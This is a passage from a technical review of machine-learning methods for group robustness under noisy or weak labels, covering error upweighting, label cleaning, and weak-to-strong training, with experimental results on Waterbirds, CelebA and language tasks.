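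In this case, upweighting rewards the model for using the background. At λ = 1, a rule based on the background agrees with labels carrying 1% more of the total weight than a rule based on the bird does. At λ = 50, the difference is 14%. With the random supervisor, the same increase in λ raises the bird rule's lead from 4% to 58%. For two classes, entropy selection changes from helpful to harmful when e_min rises above one half.

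A real identification model might select fewer of these pictures than the table assumes. If most waterbirds on land are labelled "landbird", the absolute-error loss favours that label, and the model may become confident in it. Entropy selection would then miss the minority instead of amplifying its wrong labels. All of END's classification tests used randomly flipped labels, so they do not show which would happen with a weak supervisor.

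Label errors that cluster on one species are a problem for entropy as well. If half of the sparrows have the label "waterbird", a model trained on those labels will be unsure about sparrows, so END may select them. Adding copies of these sparrows would leave wrong labels as common as right ones.

### Systematic errors and simple rules

BR-DRO's response to systematic errors would depend on whether the learner fits them. A waterbird on land mislabelled "landbird" has a low loss for a learner that uses the background, so the adversary would not upweight it. The method would then behave like JTT with a modest λ, which could be enough for a supervisor that relies on the background.

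Mislabelled sparrows, by contrast, have a high loss once the learner has learned about birds in general, and the simple rule "looks like a sparrow, labelled 'waterbird'" picks them out, so the adversary could upweight them. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* proves that a smaller γ makes the worst-case loss on the training data a better estimate of the worst-case loss on new data, but adds that if a simple rule can still separate the mislabelled points, upweighting them would presumably make the learner memorise noise.

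The closest experimental evidence concerns GEORGE, which clusters each class's examples by a network's internal features and then minimises the loss of the worst cluster. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* suggests that GEORGE implicitly constrains its weights, because it cannot upweight arbitrary points. In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) planted a small share of harmful examples in the training data, including groups of deliberately mislabelled pictures. On Waterbirds, GEORGE's smallest cluster contained 98.5% of the planted examples and 93.4% of the waterbirds on land. JTT selected at least 98% of the planted examples on both Waterbirds and CelebA.

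Even a method that does not select examples by their individual losses can thus treat wrong labels that follow a pattern as a minority group. However, the planted examples were designed to do harm, and a weak supervisor's errors may be less uniform. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues did not test BR-DRO.

### Comparison with trusted examples

Two newer methods use a signal that comes from outside the weak labels, namely a small set of examples with correct labels and group records. Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, estimate how the loss on trusted examples would change if a training example had slightly more weight:

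influence of example i = −gᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the example's own loss, g is the gradient of the loss on the trusted examples, and H is now the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted training loss. A negative value means the extra weight would help. A mislabelled landbird would tend to have a positive value, because learning its label makes the model worse on trusted landbirds. Qiao and colleagues retrain only the network's last layer, which makes H small enough to compute, and concentrate on the trusted groups with the highest error. They then repeat the calculation with the new weights, so an example that has lost its weight can regain it.

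POTER, a method from Jo and colleagues, compares each training picture with trusted minority pictures whose true class matches the training picture's given label. The table shows the results such a comparison would give.

| Picture and weak label | Trusted pictures for comparison | Bird | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land, "landbird" | Landbirds on water | Same kind | Different |
| Landbird on land, "waterbird" | Waterbirds on land | Different kind | Same |
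| Waterbird on land, "waterbird" | Waterbirds on land | Same kind | Same |
| Waterbird on land, "landbird" | Landbirds on water | Different kind | Different |

Only the minority picture with a correct label matches in both respects. To turn this into weights, POTER finds the way to move the training data onto the trusted data that minimises the total squared distance between the pictures' features. Each training example gets a score fᵢ for how much extra weight on it would raise this total, and its weight is proportional to exp(−fᵢ/τ). A smaller τ makes the weights differ more. With the original Waterbirds labels, the average weight was 10.19 for waterbirds on land and 1.87 for waterbirds on water, where 1 is the weight under ordinary training.

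With 30% of the labels flipped at random, POTER's worst-group accuracy was 85.3% on Waterbirds and 78.2% on CelebA. In a separate study at the same noise level, END scored 81.8% and 77.8% without using trusted examples to set its weights. Jo and colleagues also tested POTER in the case where entropy selection should fail according to the count, by flipping 60% of the minority labels and none of the majority labels. POTER still scored 78.3% on Waterbirds and 84.8% on CelebA. They criticise END for its weaker results on clean data but left it out of their noise experiments, so the prediction about entropy selection remains untested.

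## Does it help to clean the labels before upweighting?

If wrong labels spoil the error set, an obvious remedy is to remove them before upweighting. Most methods from research on noisy labels trust the examples with low loss and drop or relabel the rest. This works because networks tend to learn simple patterns before they memorise wrong labels, which is why the approach is widely used, according to *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026).

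Co-teaching, one of these methods, trains two networks at once. In each batch, each network picks the examples on which its own loss is lowest, and the other network trains on them. Another, DivideMix, fits a mixture of two Gaussians (overlapping bell curves) to the losses of all training examples. It keeps the labels of examples that probably belong to the low-loss curve and replaces the other labels with the model's predictions.

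Such methods can work very well on balanced data. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested ten of them on medical images in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*. In one dataset, which has nine kinds of tissue in roughly equal numbers, about half of the labels were replaced with wrong ones that a trained network scored as plausible. Ordinary training reached 76.6% at its best epoch, and DivideMix reached 92.3%. This noise is only partly systematic, because the image influences which wrong label it gets, but the images to mislabel are chosen at random.

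### What the low-loss rule does to rare groups

Error upweighting treats a high loss as a sign of a minority example, whereas the low-loss rule treats it as a sign of a wrong label. Suppose that, in the idealised task, 10% of the Waterbirds training labels are wrong at random, and we first apply the low-loss rule using a model that has learned only the background. The model's high-loss examples are then exactly the error set.

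| Treatment of the error set | Wrong labels left | Majority pictures with right labels | Minority pictures with right labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | about 480 | about 4,100 | about 216 |
| Drop it | about 24 | about 4,100 | 0 |
| Relabel it with the model's predictions | 240 | 4,555 | 0 |

Dropping the error set is the same as setting λ to 0. It lowers the share of wrong labels, the usual measure of success, from 10% to 0.6%. But the only minority pictures left are the 24 mislabelled ones, and a rule that uses only the background now fits every label.

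Relabelling halves the number of wrong labels, but those that remain are all in the minority. The labels are now the same as those from a supervisor that relies entirely on the background. Upweighting cannot repair them afterwards, because a second model that uses the background would match every label and leave no errors to upweight.

Ahn and Yun tested the order of cleaning and upweighting with real cleaning methods, including Co-teaching and DivideMix. They counted the mislabelled majority examples and the correctly labelled minority examples that remained after cleaning. Nearly all the methods reduced the mislabelled majority examples from almost 5,000 to close to zero, but the methods also removed most of the correctly labelled minority examples. The starting count of almost 5,000 fits their coloured MNIST set with 10% noise and 1% minority examples, which would contain only about 490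 correctly labelled minority images.

A second run multiplied the loss of every minority example by 50 before cleaning, whether its label was right or wrong. The cleaning methods then removed the wrong labels and kept the minority. With that weight, a group that makes up 1% of the images has about a third of the total weight, so the network learns it and its loss falls. A real learner could not copy this step, because it requires knowing which examples belong to the minority. But the experiment shows that the low-loss rule can spare the minority if the minority's weight is raised first.

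Ahn and Yun tested seven methods for noisy labels, without any upweighting, on coloured MNIST with 9% wrong labels and 1% minority examples. Six of the seven had lower accuracy than ordinary training. DivideMix reached 20.5%, about half of ordinary training's 39.2%.

### Unequal benefits from noise-aware training

The low-loss rule can harm rare classes in the same way as rare groups. On DermaMNIST, a collection of skin lesion photographs with very uneven class sizes, Ma and colleagues found that the rule discarded every correctly labelled image of two rare classes, and accuracy on those classes was zero. Their remedy includes a separate loss threshold for each class, so that images of a rare class are compared only with each other. This would help less on Waterbirds, because a waterbird on land and a mislabelled landbird on land both have the label "waterbird", so the same threshold would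 apply to both.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) compared how noise-aware training performs on a majority and a minority group. They turned CIFAR-10 photographs into a two-class task and inverted 30% of them to create the minority group. They flipped labels at random and trained with three noise-aware methods, including DivideMix. Calibration (how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy) held up for the majority while fewer than 25% of the labels were wrong, but for the minority it was sensitive even to low levels of label error.

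The noise was equally common in both groups here, so the difference must come from the training. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that in ordinary training, a large group still has enough correct labels to learn from when some are wrong, while a small group may not. This experiment measured calibration, not accuracy, and did not measure how many minority examples each method discarded. Still, the problem should be worse in Waterbirds, where the minority share is 5% rather than 30%.

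No loss threshold can fully separate hard, correctly labeled examples from mislabeled ones if their losses overlap. Pan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking*, note that a low threshold misses many of the hard examples with correct labels, while a high one admits many wrong labels. They propose tracking how the model's confidence changes during training instead of relying on the loss alone, and report that this improves several existing cleaning methods.

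The trend in an example's loss may be less informative when the difficulty comes from a spurious feature. Nam and colleagues found that the loss on minority examples rises at first in ordinary training, so for a while both the loss and its trend would make a correctly labelled waterbird in a forest look mislabelled. But if a supervisor labels nearly every waterbird in a forest "landbird", the network learns that label early and becomes steadily more confident in it. The loss is then low and falling, and the low-loss rule classes the label as clean.

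### Entropy first, cleaning second

Ahn and Yun's method, DENEB (denoising after entropy-based debiasing), reverses the usual order. It raises the weight of the minority first, using a signal that does not depend on the given label, and deals with wrong labels afterwards. It has three steps:

1. Train an identification model on all the data for 5 to 10 epochs. From then on, fit a Gaussian mixture to the losses at the start of each epoch, and train only on examples whose probability of belonging to the low-loss group is above a threshold.
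2. Compute the identification model's predictive entropy H for each training example.
3. Train the final model with a noise-resistant method, drawing example i for each batch with a probability proportional to its entropy, Hᵢ / Σ H.

The first step uses the low-loss rule to make a model more biased. The rule removes minority examples along with the wrong labels, so the model learns mainly from the correctly labelled majority. This would be a fault in a final model, but here it is useful. The model's prediction for a mislabelled landbird on land has low entropy, because the picture resembles the majority examples, while its predictions for minority pictures have higher entropy.

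The second step determines how much the minority gains. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the entropy was 0.04 for a landbird on land and 0.58 for a waterbird on land. If these values held for the two groups as a whole, a minority of 5% would fill about 43% of each batch. With random noise, the share of wrong labels within each group would not change.

Ahn and Yun got the best results with generalized cross-entropy for the third step. This loss gives improbable labels low weight, which is safer once the minority is common enough for the model to learn it. The table compares DENEB with three methods for noisy labels used alone, all scored on test sets without the training bias.

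| Dataset | Wrong labels | Ordinary training | GCE alone | Co-teaching | DivideMix | DENEB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST, 1% minority | 9% | 39.2% | 19.5% | 41.9% | 20.5% | 91.8% |
| Coloured MNIST, 5% minority | 45% | 70.1% | 73.5% | 76.6% | 33.7% | 94.6% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 1% minority | 9% | 25.4% | 25.0% | 25.1% | 18.9% | 26.1% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 5% minority | 45% | 31.9% | 30.7% | 26.8% | 22.0% | 35.3% |
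| BAR | 8% | 54.4% | 56.4% | 55.0% | 52.0% | 62.3% |
| BFFHQ | 5% | 71.4% | 68.5% | 69.3% | 72.2% | 75.2% |

The first row is the best evidence on which step should come first. GCE loss scored 19.5% alone and 91.8% after entropy sampling. On coloured MNIST, Ahn and Yun also tried other upweighting methods followed by cleaning, and DENEB's weights gave the best result with every cleaning method.

On corrupted CIFAR-10 with 1% minority examples, the gain of 0.6 points is within the spread between runs. As with JTT, a shortage of useful pictures may limit the gain. The chosen temperature may also have weakened the sampling. DENEB can divide the model's outputs by a temperature before computing the entropy, and the search chose 10 for this dataset, the highest value on its list. A high temperature makes all the predictions less confident, which brings the entropies closer together and the sampling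 closer to uniform.

DENEB needed no trusted examples in these tests, because Ahn and Yun chose its settings on validation data with the same noise and bias as the training set. It added a modest amount of computing time, taking about 15 minutes to train on coloured MNIST compared with 6 for ordinary training. However, the best threshold in the first step ranged from 0.1 on one version of coloured MNIST to 0.9 on the other.

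All of the noise was random. If a supervisor instead labels 60% of the waterbirds on land "landbird", the wrong labels match the background, so they have a low loss and pass the filter in the first step. Training on them would make the identification model more confident about such pictures, so DENEB, like END, might miss the minority. Even if it sampled these pictures often, most of their labels would be wrong, and the noise-resistant loss would favour the more common label. The order of operations protects the minority from the cleaning step, but it cannot help if most of the minority's labels are already wrong.

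### Removing outliers from the error set

A smaller change to JTT leaves the identification model as it is and removes suspicious examples from its error set. Chen, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2022), in *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities*, represent each training example by a vector x of features from late in the identification model. They measure how far x lies from the mean μ of all examples with the same given label:

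M² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here M is the Mahalanobis distance and Σ is the covariance matrix of the class, so differences count for less in directions where the class varies a lot. The method removes misclassified examples from the error set if their distance is above a cut-off, meaning that they look unlike the rest of their class. By the paper's formula, these examples stay in the training set at ordinary weight, as if λ were 1 for them.

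Chen and colleagues tested this on MultiNLI and on FEVER, in which a classifier decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or does neither. Negation words are the spurious feature in both datasets. The researchers added no label noise, so the only wrong labels were those already in the datasets.

| Method | FEVER, average | FEVER, worst group | MultiNLI, average | MultiNLI, worst group |
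|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.8% | 48.6% ± 0.7 | 84.9% | 72.0% ± 1.0 |
| JTT | 86.8% | 50.5% ± 3.5 | 83.0% | 75.5% ± 1.5 |
| JTT without outliers | 87.4% | 50.2% ± 2.8 | 83.0% | 77.3% ± 0.4 |

Chen and colleagues also checked 100 outliers and 100 other examples from each dataset by hand. On FEVER, they found 24 annotation errors among the outliers and one among the others. On MultiNLI, they found 10 among the outliers and four among the others. The filter does find wrong labels, but at least three quarters of the outliers they checked in each dataset had no annotation error. It is also unclear whether removing errors caused the gain on MultiNLI. The group that improved was neutral sentence pairs with a negation word, and the filter removed few or none of those pairs. Most of the outliers came from another class, entailment, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the outliers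 had affected the boundaries between the classes.

Consistent errors would largely escape this filter, and a short calculation (not from the paper) shows why. Suppose a share f of the examples with a given label form a cluster, such as sparrows that the supervisor always calls "waterbird". The cluster pulls the class mean towards itself and increases the covariance in its own direction. However different the sparrows look, the squared distance from the class mean to the centre of their cluster cannot exceed

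(1 − f) / f

The strictest filter that Chen and colleagues tried corresponds to a cut-off of about 18.5 on the squared distance. If a cluster makes up more than about 5% of its class, its centre stays below this cut-off, although individual examples at its edge might still exceed it.

Outlier removal could miss common random errors for the same reason. With 10% of the Waterbirds labels flipped, about 368 landbirds would join about 1,002 real waterbirds under the label "waterbird". They would make up 27% of the class, and the limit on their squared distance would be 2.7. Outlier removal therefore suits datasets with occasional, unusual errors, where JTT is already fairly safe. Chen and colleagues tried λ values only up to 4.

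### Correcting labels from neighbours

Stromberg and colleagues correct the labels before running RAD, the last-layer method related to JTT whose performance collapsed under noise. For each example, they take the features from an already trained network, find the k examples with the most similar features, and replace the example's label with the majority label among those k. One round of voting is enough in practice. RAD then builds its error set from the corrected labels.

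Correcting labels by a vote among neighbours relies on the network's features grouping examples by their true class. If an example's neighbours all belong to its class and 30% of labels are wrong at random, a vote among 5 neighbours is wrong about 16% of the time, and a vote among 21 only 2.6%. Stromberg and colleagues also found that noisier labels required more neighbours. On coloured MNIST, where each class forms several smaller clusters, they had to use fewer neighbours because a large neighbourhood can include examples from the other class.

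In their own tests, they took the features from a network trained on clean labels. Jo and colleagues repeated the method with noisy labels throughout training. The table gives worst-group accuracy from both studies.

| Dataset and method | Clean labels | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, RAD | 91.2% | 79.3% | 50.7% | 19.5% |
| Waterbirds, neighbour correction, clean features | 90.9% | 90.7% | 89.9% | 86.9% |
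| Waterbirds, neighbour correction, noise throughout | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
| CelebA, RAD | 83.9% | 81.8% | 0% | 0% |
| CelebA, neighbour correction, clean features | 83.9% | 83.2% | 82.3% | 79.5% |
| CelebA, neighbour correction, noise throughout | 83.9% | 80.0% | 78.1% | 70.2% |

With clean features, the correction removes almost all of the effect of random noise. On Waterbirds at 30% noise, about 18 points of the result depend on those features, which a student trained only on weak labels would not have. Without clean features, the result is still far better than that of uncorrected RAD.

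Stromberg and colleagues retrained the last layer on the validation split, which in Waterbirds has no correlation between bird and background. This also favours cleaning, because waterbirds on land are as common there as waterbirds on water and so have plenty of correctly labelled neighbours of their own kind. The original training set has only 56 waterbirds on land, and filling a vote of 21 neighbours with them would take more than a third of the group. If the features also reflected the background, the other votes could come from landbirds in similar forests.

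Voting makes the labels worse wherever most labels in a neighbourhood are wrong. Suppose the supervisor mislabels 60% of the waterbirds on land, and their neighbours are other waterbirds on land. A vote among 21 neighbours then gives the wrong label about 83% of the time, which raises e_min from 0.60 to 0.83. The λ needed for the right labels to outweigh the wrong ones in this group rises from just above 1.5 to above 4.7, and using more neighbours raises the threshold further.

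Jo and colleagues tested this kind of noise by flipping labels only in the minority groups. With 10% of the labels there wrong, neighbour correction followed by RAD had a worst-group accuracy of 88.1% on Waterbirds and 79.4% on CelebA. With 60% wrong, CelebA was down to 63.7% and Waterbirds to only 7.5%. If the minority groups keep their usual 5% share of Waterbirds, even the 60% rate makes only about 3% of all training labels wrong, so the problem would be hard to detect from an estimate of overall label quality.

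A weak supervisor's errors could be even harder to correct. Jo and colleagues flipped labels at random within the minority, so a few neighbourhoods could still have a correct majority by luck. If a supervisor always labels sparrows in a forest "waterbird", all the neighbours of a mislabelled sparrow have the same wrong label, so the vote doesn't correct it.

Trusted examples can correct for such a neighbourhood, because their labels do not come from the supervisor. Qiao and colleagues weight each training example by its estimated effect on a trusted set. When they added label noise to the training data, their method gave almost every mislabelled minority example a weight close to zero. It needs no separate cleaning step, because the weighting can remove harmful minority examples as well as upweight useful ones.

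## What happens when the labels come from a weaker model?

Flipping labels at random roughly imitates a weaker model's mistakes. The usual way to study real mistakes is weak-to-strong training, in which a larger student model learns from a smaller model's labels. Burns and colleagues train the smaller model on half of a dataset and have it label the other half for the student. They also train another copy of the larger model on correct labels to measure how well the student could have done, and they call that performance the ceiling.

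They summarise the outcome as the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

A PGR of 0 means that the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that the weak labels worked as well as correct ones. In a test on ImageNet, AlexNet, an old network, labelled pictures with 56.6% accuracy. A student built on a newer network reached 64.2% when trained on those labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones. It therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between AlexNet's accuracy and its own accuracy with correct labels, a PGR of 0.42.

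The main tests used language models from the GPT-4 family, and students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. They recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. These figures date from 2023 and average over all test examples, so we can't tell from them whether the students also improved on rare groups.

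### Where a weak model's errors fall

A model trained on skewed data makes most of its mistakes on the kinds of examples that were rare in that data. The group accuracies reported for ordinary training on Waterbirds indicate the size of this effect. Suppose a network with those accuracies labelled 4,795 new pictures with the same mix of groups as the training set.

| Group | Pictures | Error rate | Wrong labels |
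|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.7% | about 24 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 3.7% | about 39 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 26.7% | about 49 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 27.4% | about 15 |

The minority makes up 5% of the pictures but gets half of the wrong labels. The error rate is about 27% for the minority (e_min) and 1.4% for the majority (e_maj). Random flips at the same overall rate would mislabel about six minority pictures instead of 64.

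The gap can be much wider. Sagawa and colleagues stopped one network after a single pass through the data. As a supervisor, it would be only slightly less accurate on average than the first one, but it would mislabel about 93% of its worst group.

Direct measurements of weak labels by group are harder to find. Liu, Dong and Lei offer indirect evidence in their study of weak-to-strong training under spurious correlations. They trained supervisors on skewed data, had them label balanced data, and plotted the students' predictive entropy on each example after training. The examples with the lowest entropy, where the students were most certain, came almost entirely from the majority group, and the supervisor had labelled nearly all of them correctly. Most of the supervisor's errors must therefore be among the less certain examples, which include nearly all of the minority group. The plots do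 not split the errors by group, so they give no values for e_maj and e_min.

### Whether students copy the errors

A student that reproduced its supervisor perfectly would be no more accurate than the supervisor. Burns and colleagues found that students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which is only possible if the students copied some errors. If a supervisor is right on 80% of examples and the student agrees with it on 90%, they can agree on the right answer for at most 80%. They must therefore share a wrong answer on at least 10% of examples, which is half of the supervisor's errors.

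The copying often came late in training. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy against true labels tended to rise and then fall, sometimes before the student had seen all the data once. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy against true labels peaked gave a PGR 15 percentage points higher than training to the end. Using weak labels to choose the stopping point gave only about a third of that improvement.

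Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have a hard time fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data. They also warn that this may not last, because a very capable model could be good at predicting what its human supervisors would say.

Their synthetic tests separate the effect of the number of errors from the effect of their pattern. In one test, the supervisor was a simple classifier that saw only some of the student's features, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's labels exactly. The student ended up hardly more accurate than the supervisor. When they replaced the supervisor's errors with the same number of random label flips, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

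In another test, they gave several sets of labels the same error rate but put the errors in different places, such as on the longest inputs or on the examples that a well-trained large model found hardest. The results differed widely. Students quickly learned the errors on long inputs, but often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random. Finally, they made copying trivial by writing the supervisor's answer into the input, and average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002.

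Supervisor errors that are easy to copy also affect which examples get upweighted. If the identification model has learned to label every sparrow a "waterbird", as the supervisor does, its predictions match the wrong labels and the sparrows stay out of the error set. They keep their ordinary weight, and the final model can still learn the same wrong rule from them.

### Errors that models share

A student may also make its supervisor's mistakes without copying them, because both models had similar weaknesses from the start. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guesses among the wrong options. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard,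 the figures were 42% and 13%.

More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The regression that Kim and colleagues fitted to the HELM data predicts that two models from different companies, both one standard deviation above average in accuracy, would give the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions they both get wrong.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions. Taking a vote among more weak supervisors may therefore do little to remove errors from the labels.

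*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models estimate unfamiliar quantities. The models' average errors on each question correlated at 0.83, but extreme quantities inflate this figure. More robust measures give 0.64 to 0.67. The correlation was not noticeably stronger within a model family. Kim and colleagues found more agreement between models from the same developer, but in both studies unrelated models also shared many errors.

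With two classes, two models that are both wrong necessarily give the same answer, so what matters is how often they fail on the same examples. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure this relative to chance. For two classes and definite predictions, their measure is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

where c_obs is how often the models agree and c_exp is how often they would agree if their errors were independent. Two models that are each 90% accurate would agree on 82% of examples by chance. If they agree on 91%, κ is 0.5, and both are wrong on 5.5% of examples. More than half of the supervisor's errors then never show up as a disagreement, so no method that works from disagreements can find them.

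Across 15 datasets and 12 pairs of supervisor and student, Goel and colleagues found that students gained more on tasks where they differed more from their supervisors. They also found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable. This is compatible with large students copying fewer errors, because those students had much smaller supervisors and the growing similarity is among capable models. But as supervisors improve, students may have less to add to the supervisors' labels.

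### Minority shares in two datasets

Unlike these studies, Liu, Dong and Lei separate majority from minority groups, using a mathematical model with two training sets. The supervisor learns from correctly sourced but noisy labels on data with a minority share p_W, then labels the student's data, which has a minority share p_S. The test data has a minority share p_test.

The task in their model is to predict a number. Each input has core features and also group features, which differ on average between majority and minority. The supervisor's internal representation mixes the two kinds of feature heavily, while the student's separates them better. The results are simplest if the two models represent the group in unrelated ways and the student has plenty of data. Up to a common factor, the expected errors are then

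supervisor: k + R(p_test − p_W)²

student: 1 + R(p_S − p_W)²

Here k is one more than the number of group features the supervisor uses, and R measures how far apart the two groups are in those features. The first formula reflects a familiar property of regression, that predictions are most reliable near the centre of the training data. The student can't reproduce the supervisor's dependence on group features, so it learns an average of the supervisor's predictions over the student's data. That average is most accurate if that data has the same mix of groups as the supervisor's.

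The table applies the formulas to a balanced test set, with k = 2 and R = 10 chosen for illustration.

| Minority share, supervisor's data | Minority share, student's data | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 5% | 50% | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 50% | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 5% | 2.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 |

For a given supervisor, the gain shrinks as the two shares diverge, and it can become negative no matter how much data the student has. Balancing the student's data therefore hurts if the supervisor learned from skewed data, because the student then relies more on labels for examples the supervisor had little training on. In this simple case, the student's error does not depend on p_test, so the student does equally well on both groups. If the student's group features resemble the supervisor's, the student can copy more of the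 supervisor's errors and the gain is smaller, which agrees with what Goel and colleagues found for language models.

Error upweighting changes the minority's share of the student's training weight. With correct labels, JTT raised that share on Waterbirds from 5% to 39%. In the example above, the same change would raise the student's error from 1.0 to 2.2 if the supervisor's data had a 5% minority, but lower it from 3.0 to 1.1 if the supervisor's data was balanced. The comparison is rough because the formulas treat all minority examples alike, while JTT in a two-class task mainly upweights the correctly labelled ones.

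The theory also leaves out an important kind of supervisor, one that labels by the background and would keep doing so even with more data of the same kind. Liu, Dong and Lei prove that with unlimited data their supervisor would find the right rule exactly, whatever its minority share, so all its errors come from having too few noisy labels.

### Tests on four image datasets

Liu, Dong and Lei then tested the prediction about minority shares with real classifiers. They froze five pretrained image networks and trained only a final classification layer on each, which gave ten pairs of a weaker supervisor and a stronger student. Besides Waterbirds and BFFHQ, they used two datasets with artificial combinations of objects and backgrounds. BG-COCO shows cats mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors. ImageNet-9 has nine kinds of object, and every training picture in its skewed version has a background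 typical of its class. The original minority shares are 5% for Waterbirds and BG-COCO, 0.5% for BFFHQ and zero for ImageNet-9.

The first experiment trained each supervisor on balanced data and raised the minority share of the student's data, which the theory predicts will increase the gain. The second trained each supervisor on data with the original skew and raised the student's minority share to 50%, which should reduce the gain. The table gives the number of pairs, out of ten, that behaved as predicted. ImageNet-9 has no clearly defined worst group.

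| Dataset | Balanced supervisor, average accuracy | Balanced supervisor, worst group | Biased supervisor, average accuracy | Biased supervisor, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 10 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| BFFHQ | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| BG-COCO | 9 | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| ImageNet-9 | 7 | – | 9 | – |

The first prediction held in 29 of 30 worst-group comparisons, but the second, more surprising one held in only 22. Since the supervisor stayed the same while the student's data changed, a smaller gain means the student became less accurate. In those 22 cases, replacing majority pictures with minority pictures made the student worse on its worst group.

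Adding minority examples normally helps that group when the labels are ordinary, but weak labels can reverse this effect. The eight exceptions suggest that the reversal depends on the models. The theory allows for this, because the student's best minority share moves away from the supervisor's share when the two models represent the groups similarly.

### Retraining on confident examples

Liu, Dong and Lei propose a remedy that starts with ordinary weak-to-strong training. They then rank the student's training examples by predictive entropy, keep the fraction with the lowest entropy, and retrain the student on those examples with GCE. They kept between 20% and 100% of the examples, or at most 60% if the supervisor was biased and the student's data was balanced. LfF uses GCE to make a model more biased, but here GCE limits the influence of wrong labels that remain in the subset.

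They tested the method on the two combinations with the largest difference between minority shares. The table shows the average relative improvement over ordinary weak-to-strong training, so a rise in accuracy from 50% to 55% counts as 10%.

| Dataset | Balanced supervisor, skewed student data: average | Worst group | Biased supervisor, balanced student data: average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
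| Waterbirds | 6.3% | 10.1% | 7.7% | 32.2% |
| BFFHQ | 5.5% | 4.1% | 3.1% | 3.6% |
| BG-COCO | 10.5% | 11.8% | 4.5% | 3.7% |
| ImageNet-9 | 12.2% | – | 11.2% | – |

Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 comparisons. The three exceptions all involved a biased supervisor and MAE, a network pretrained to fill in hidden parts of pictures. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds improved by 21.1% overall, but this averages two very different results, and most of the gain came from the biased supervisors.

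With a biased supervisor and balanced data, selecting the confident subset drops more minority than majority examples. This is nearly the reverse of JTT, which gives the minority more weight, yet worst-group accuracy went up. One explanation, based on the theory, is that dropping minority examples brings the student's minority share back towards the supervisor's. Another possible explanation is that many of the supervisor's minority labels are wrong, so a student that already has good features for recognising birds may do better without them.

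Removing one part of the method at a time suggests that the selection matters. On Waterbirds with a biased supervisor, retraining on all the data instead of only the confident part lowered worst-group accuracy by 8.6 points, while replacing GCE with ordinary cross-entropy lowered it by 2.4. With a balanced supervisor and skewed student data, GCE mattered more than the selection: replacing it lowered accuracy by 5.2 points, compared with 3.6 for retraining on all the data.

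Burns and colleagues had less success with similar methods. GCE on its own gave no improvement in their language tests. Keeping only the examples on which the supervisor was most confident helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate. The two studies differ in data and models, and Burns and colleagues used the supervisor's confidence rather than the student's. A supervisor that relies on the background can be confident and wrong about a waterbird in a forest, while a student with better features may be unsure.

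### Two ways to read a disagreement

The method that worked best for Burns and colleagues on language tasks also relies on the student's judgement. They call it an auxiliary confidence loss:

L = (1 − α) · CE(student, weak label) + α · CE(student, student's own choice)

The student's own choice is the class it currently favours, treated as certain. Over the first fifth of training, the weight α rises from zero to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. The students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, and in a few settings they were closer to the truth than to the labels they had trained on. The loss helped little or did harm when supervisor and student were close in size.

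The confidence loss and JTT respond in opposite ways when the model disagrees with a weak label. Suppose a picture with a forest background has the weak label "waterbird", but the model classifies it as a landbird. JTT treats this as the model's error and trains the final model on "waterbird" with a weight of λ. With α at 0.75, the confidence loss instead sets the student's target to 75% "landbird" and 25% "waterbird", which treats the student as more likely to be right. Neither method checks whether the label is correct.

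For two classes, a simple count decides which assumption is right more often. Within one group, let m be the share of examples that the model gets wrong, e the share that the supervisor labels wrongly, and b the share on which both are wrong. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the label is the right one in this share of cases:

(m − b) / (m + e − 2b)

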